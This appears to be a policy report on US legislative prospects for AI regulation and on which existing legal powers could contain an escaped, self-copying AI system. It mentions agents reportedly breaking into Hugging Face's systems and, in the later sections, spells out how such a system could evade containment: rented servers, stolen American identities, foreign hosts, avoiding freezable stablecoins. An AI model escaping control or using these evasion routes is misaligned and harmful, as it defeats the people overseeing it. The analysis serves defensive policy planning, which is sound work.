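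This year members of Congress attached three bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) shows that the plan was already under way in July, when Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still the Armed Services Committee's version.

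On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the chip bills needed to join the final package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (Faisal, 2026). Senator Dave McCormick, the sponsor of the Senate's remote access bill, supports the remote access language in one of the chip bills. That language concerns Chinese companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centres, so it probably wouldn't give BIS power over people who use a hosted AI model. Both chambers still have to pass the package.

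Congressional leaders can remove such additions until the last moment. In 2025 they dropped another chip bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. They also left out a measure that would have overridden state AI laws, although Trump wanted it, as MeriTalk reported. But Congress is unusually able to pass the defence bill over a President's objections. In December 2020 Trump vetoed it, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects technology companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode the veto within nine days, the only time it did so in his first term.

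### Prospects in December 2026

The autumn of 2026 gave some idea of how Congress responds to warnings without a disaster. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in mid-September, after the AI companies' warnings, that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick way to do it. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the election had almost gone. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards.

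Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week, several of them told Roll Call. By the end of the month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). More than four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Congress had passed no law in response, so an incident without visible public harm does not seem to be enough to make it act quickly.

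Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will take control of Congress in January. The outgoing Congress has little time left. Government funding and the Defense Production Act both expire on 11 December. Smith notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from liability when they share information about attacks, expires the same day. *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats boycotted a Senate Commerce Committee meeting on 18 November, leaving the fate of several bipartisan cybersecurity bills uncertain. A major AI bill is therefore very unlikely to pass this year, except possibly as part of the defence bill.

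The new Congress will probably be more favourable to AI regulation. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to become its chair. In September she called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, has cited Representative Lori Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

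Their bill would also stop states for three years from enforcing their own laws on AI development. Many Republicans and AI companies want a single national standard. But some Democrats oppose overriding state laws, and one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier models, so a weak federal law could leave the country with fewer restrictions than it has now.

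Trump remains the largest obstacle. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax". He has since softened his tone, and in early November Reuters quoted him as saying that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. The TikTok law and the House's remote access bill both passed with more than two thirds of the vote, but they were aimed mainly at China. No bill restricting American AI developers has won similar support.

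A serious incident could quickly move Congress to act. Bills are already drafted, including some that would create standby powers. One, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. If Trump asked for such a power after an attack on hospitals, Congress could probably pass a short bill within a week or two. Democrats might be wary of giving him broad power over companies he has already fought with, and would have good reason to demand an early expiry date. If he preferred to rely on his existing powers, Congress would probably take months to pass anything, because supporters would need a two-thirds majority to override his veto.

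## What each route could do about an escaped AI system

Until Congress passed a new law, officials would have to use existing powers against the escaped AI system in the opening example. They could close many of its American accounts within a day, partly because most companies would readily drop such a customer. They would have much more trouble with foreign servers, accounts in American names and weights that anyone can download. Some of their fastest tools are ordinary law enforcement powers that don't require a declared emergency.

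### Search warrants and botnet takedowns

The Justice Department has years of experience with software that spreads by itself. It regularly shuts down botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have secretly infected and control remotely, and it usually does so with a warrant. A judge can let agents seize a server or its data if they show probable cause, meaning a fair probability, that the server or data is connected with a crime. The judge can sign the warrant the same day, and agents normally have 14 days to carry it out.

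In March 2026, investigators with a court's approval seized web domains and American virtual private servers that ran four botnets, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, including routers and webcams. An escaped AI system could easily rent a virtual private server, which is a share of a machine that a hosting company rents to a customer. Investigators could seize the system's American servers in the same way once they identified them.

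Hijacked computers are harder to deal with because they belong to many people in many places. The United States has 94 federal court districts, and before 2016 agents generally needed a separate warrant in each district where they wanted to search. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that one judge can now approve remote searches across the country if agents are investigating a violation of the part of federal hacking law that covers damage to computers, and the damaged computers are in at least five districts.

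Agents can also repair hijacked machines remotely. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had sent commands to home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in more than 23 states. The commands collected evidence, restored the routers' settings and shut the Russians out. The government had tested the commands extensively on the affected router models beforehand, which would be difficult in the first hours of an AI incident. The operation covered only the American part of a worldwide network.

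The closest precedents for an escaped AI system are botnets with no central server, whose infected computers pass commands directly to each other. To stop one called Kelihos, the FBI fed the infected computers false routing information until they communicated only with a server the FBI controlled. The United States and three European countries disrupted another, Sality, at the end of August 2026. Sality had been infecting computers since 2003, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

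This method works because the infected computers depend on instructions from elsewhere. But each copy of an AI system could make its own plans, so cutting the copies off from each other wouldn't stop them. Government agents would have to find every copy.

A warrant also requires a suspected crime, and an AI system isn't a person who can commit one. On the first day, investigators probably wouldn't know whether a human was directing the system, and a judge would probably accept a fair chance that someone was. If investigators later found that nobody was, their legal position could weaken, though prosecutors might argue that whoever released the system had committed a crime. The five-district rule covers only computers that someone has damaged without authorisation, which may not include a server that the system has rented and paid for. A system that used rented servers would therefore be harder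 to pursue than one that broke into hospital computers.

### Treasury's anti-money-laundering orders

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) can cut a foreign bank or cryptocurrency exchange off from American banks by finding that it is "of primary money laundering concern". FinCEN doesn't need a national emergency to do this, but its general power under section 311 of the PATRIOT Act can be slow to use. In May 2025 it proposed a rule to cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian company that laundered money stolen by North Korean hackers. The ban took effect on 17 November, according to FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025).

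A ban on a named company is also fairly easy to get around. Seven months later, FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) proposed extending the ban to another company, H-Pay Service, and to any "successor entity". An AI system wouldn't need a successor company, because it could open an account at a different exchange within minutes.

Congress has created faster versions of this power for Russian illicit finance and opioid trafficking. An order against PM2BTC, a cryptocurrency exchange linked to Russian money laundering, took effect on the day FinCEN (2024) published it. The first opioid orders, against three Mexican financial institutions in June 2025, gave American firms 21 days after publication to prepare. FinCEN then postponed their start by more than six weeks, according to Morgan Lewis's *FinCEN Issues First Transaction Ban on Certain Mexico-Based Financial Institutions* (2025).

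If an exchange served an escaped AI system but had no connection with Russia or opioids, FinCEN would have to use section 311. FinCEN could quickly order American firms to record and report suspicious transactions for up to 120 days, but it would need a full rule to ban accounts.

FinCEN's orders also don't freeze money as sanctions do. Steptoe's *In Unprecedented Action, FinCEN Identifies Virtual Currency Exchange* describes a 2023 order against the exchange Bitzlato. An American firm that received cryptocurrency from Bitzlato had to reject the transfer and send the money back. If an escaped system's payment were sent back, the system could spend the money somewhere else. These orders are therefore better for isolating a careless exchange than for taking away the system's money.

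### Section 606 of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, the unused power to close or seize electronic devices in a national emergency, probably could not be used to shut down data centres. It applies to devices that emit radiation in a set range, which LawAI gives as 10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz, and that are suitable as navigational aids. Computers emit radiation in that range, but a court looking for the statute's best reading would probably not consider a server a navigational aid. Congress added the navigational condition in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers would steer by American radio signals.

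Section 606(d) fits the internet better because it covers wire communication, but it requires a war or the threat of one. An AI system with no foreign government behind it would be hard to describe as either. Closing a data centre would cut off every hospital and bank that used it, so officials would have good reason to try seizing individual servers first.

### The strongest power for each target

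The table assumes that officials have discovered the system and identified some of its accounts.

| Target | Strongest available power | How soon it takes effect | Weakest legal point | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing rental | Warrants for American servers; sanctions on foreign hosts | Warrants within a day; sanctions in days or weeks | A warrant needs a suspected crime | Unidentified accounts; foreign hosts with no American business |
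| Payments | Warrants or sanctions that freeze money held by exchanges | Within a day for a known account | Sanctions need a foreign interest in the money | Wallets the system controls itself; sellers that accept cryptocurrency directly |
| Hosted models | An is-informed letter to the developer | Within hours | Answering a prompt may not be an export | Accounts in American names; models hosted abroad |
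| Weights | An is-informed letter, if the weights are still private | Within hours | First Amendment; exclusion for published software | Every copy already downloaded |

For computing rental, the hardest part is finding the right customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies can probably tell from billing and technical data whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing it uses. The paper suggests that cloud companies could disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. But a single copy answering questions on a rented server could look much like an ordinary company's chatbot. Investigators would need more specific clues, such as a wallet or network address that several accounts shared.

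An escaped system on a foreign host would be harder still to stop. BIS could threaten to cut off the host's supply of American chips, but that wouldn't switch off the chips it already has. The remote access rule of November 2026 wouldn't help much either. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But its licence requirement starts at roughly 760 advanced chips, far more than one copy of the system would need, and Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

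In the payments row, whether the money can be frozen depends on what kind of cryptocurrency the system holds. Nobody can freeze bitcoin in a wallet that the system controls. But the issuers of the main stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, can freeze individual wallets. In 2025 Congress passed a law requiring American issuers to be able to obey lawful orders to do so. A system that understood this would avoid stablecoins, but its savings would then swing widely in value.

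An is-informed letter like the one Anthropic received bars foreign persons from accessing hosted models, but an AI system isn't a person of any nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. As those checks improve, a similar letter becomes less likely to stop an escaped system that uses a stolen American identity. The developer could do more by searching for the system's accounts and closing them, which doesn't require an order.

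### The first day, month and year

On the first day, cooperation from companies would probably achieve more than any statute. A cloud company can normally close an account that breaks its terms of service. If it believes in good faith that someone's life is in danger, it can also give the government the customer's records without a warrant. But an engineer who notices the system has to know whom to call. Wasil and colleagues recommended a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and regular drills to test the response.

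Officials could spend that day getting warrants for known servers and sending letters to the developers whose models the system was using. If there was some sign of a foreign interest, the existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks might let OFAC freeze a suspicious account while it investigated. Gruetzemacher recommends escalating step by step against a system that resists control, so it would make sense to close individual accounts before threatening a whole hosting company.

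The system in the opening example starts three copies a day and loses two, so after a month it would have 30 more. If it kept starting three a day, hosts would have to double the shutdown rate to four a day to remove those 30 in another month. That is realistic only if foreign hosts help.

Restricting the system's money would work better by then. If each copy costs a dollar an hour to run, 30 copies cost $720 a day, and a $10,000 wallet would last less than two weeks. If officials closed the exchanges through which the system was paid, it would quickly have to run fewer copies or steal. Stealing would be dangerous, but prosecutors would then have a clearer crime to charge.

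The government could also use the first month to learn how the system worked. Prosecutors could get customer records from hosting companies by warrant, as they did in 2023 against the Qakbot botnet. They could ask a judge to let them wait, generally for up to 30 days, before telling the affected customers, so that the system got no warning. The government could use the Defense Production Act to force the developer to hand over test results, as long as Congress renewed the act before it expired on 11 December. OFAC could begin listing foreign hosts that knowingly kept the system running.

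After a year, dormant copies of the system might remain, and the difficulty would be keeping the restrictions in place. An IEEPA emergency and an is-informed letter could both last that long. Warrants would be less useful at this stage because agents need fresh evidence for each new server. Courts might have ruled against some of the broader orders by then. A section 311 rule begun on the first day could have been in force for about six months.

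### How the facts change the answer

Export controls are strongest when an American developer keeps its weights private and sells access to customers abroad, such as in Germany. BIS can send that developer a letter the same day, and the government can at least plausibly argue that the customers are receiving an export. The letter would be much weaker if the developer were foreign, the weights were public, or the customers were in the United States.

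If the developer is Chinese and runs its model in China, BIS can't stop it from serving German customers. Nor can the US government use the Defense Production Act to get the developer's records, unless it has a business in the United States. Sanctions, or a ban on Americans using the service, are more plausible because the company and its property are foreign. German customers could still use the model unless their own government acted.

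If the developer is American and its customers are in Ohio, the letter has no export to restrict and IEEPA doesn't apply because no foreign interest is involved. The remaining option is the Defense Production Act, but its use is doubtful without a real shortage of chips. An escaped system can pass as a domestic customer by using an American identity, so customer nationality is a poor basis for any measure meant to contain it.

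If the developer has already published the weights, the export rules generally do not cover them. Even a lawful order to the developer would achieve little, because the German customers could run the model on their own machines.

The system in the opening example runs on public weights and could pass as an American customer, so export controls would do little to stop its copies. At most, they might keep it from using stronger American models. Officials would have to focus on its servers and money, using warrants at home and sanctions or help from foreign police abroad.

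### Measures that need Congress

Existing law doesn't give the government a secure basis for several measures that could help against an escaped system or make another escape less likely:

- **Licensing AI training inside the United States.** A training run on American servers may involve no export, foreign interest or shortage of chips, and the major questions doctrine makes it risky to stretch an old statute to cover a whole industry.
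- **Identity checks on all American cloud customers.** IEEPA supports checks meant to find foreign customers, but not a general duty to verify Americans. Heim and colleagues suggested extending record-keeping to domestic customers who use enough computing for frontier AI. A law aimed at escaped systems would have to cover much smaller rentals, which would burden many ordinary businesses.
- **A ban on publishing weights inside the country.** BIS could try to treat posting weights online as an export, because foreigners can download them. It has no power to stop one American from handing another a copy on a hard drive.
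- **Withdrawing a dangerous model from American users.** Export controls and IEEPA stop at foreign customers, and the Defense Production Act covers supply, not safety.
- **Court orders against software that nobody controls.** Prosecutors can already seek injunctions against fraud and illegal interception, as they did in 2014 against the Gameover Zeus botnet. A bill introduced in 2021 would have added hacking that damaged at least 100 computers in a year. For an escaped AI system, Congress would also need to make clear that a judge could act without a human offender.
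- **Immediate bans on exchanges that serve an escaped system.** FinCEN's fastest orders cover only Russian illicit finance and opioid trafficking. Congress could add AI systems outside human control, with a short time limit and a right of appeal for the exchange.
- **A duty to report suspected escapes.** The Cloud Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A company worried about its reputation could still stay silent. Congress could require a report within hours, whether the customer appeared to be American or foreign.
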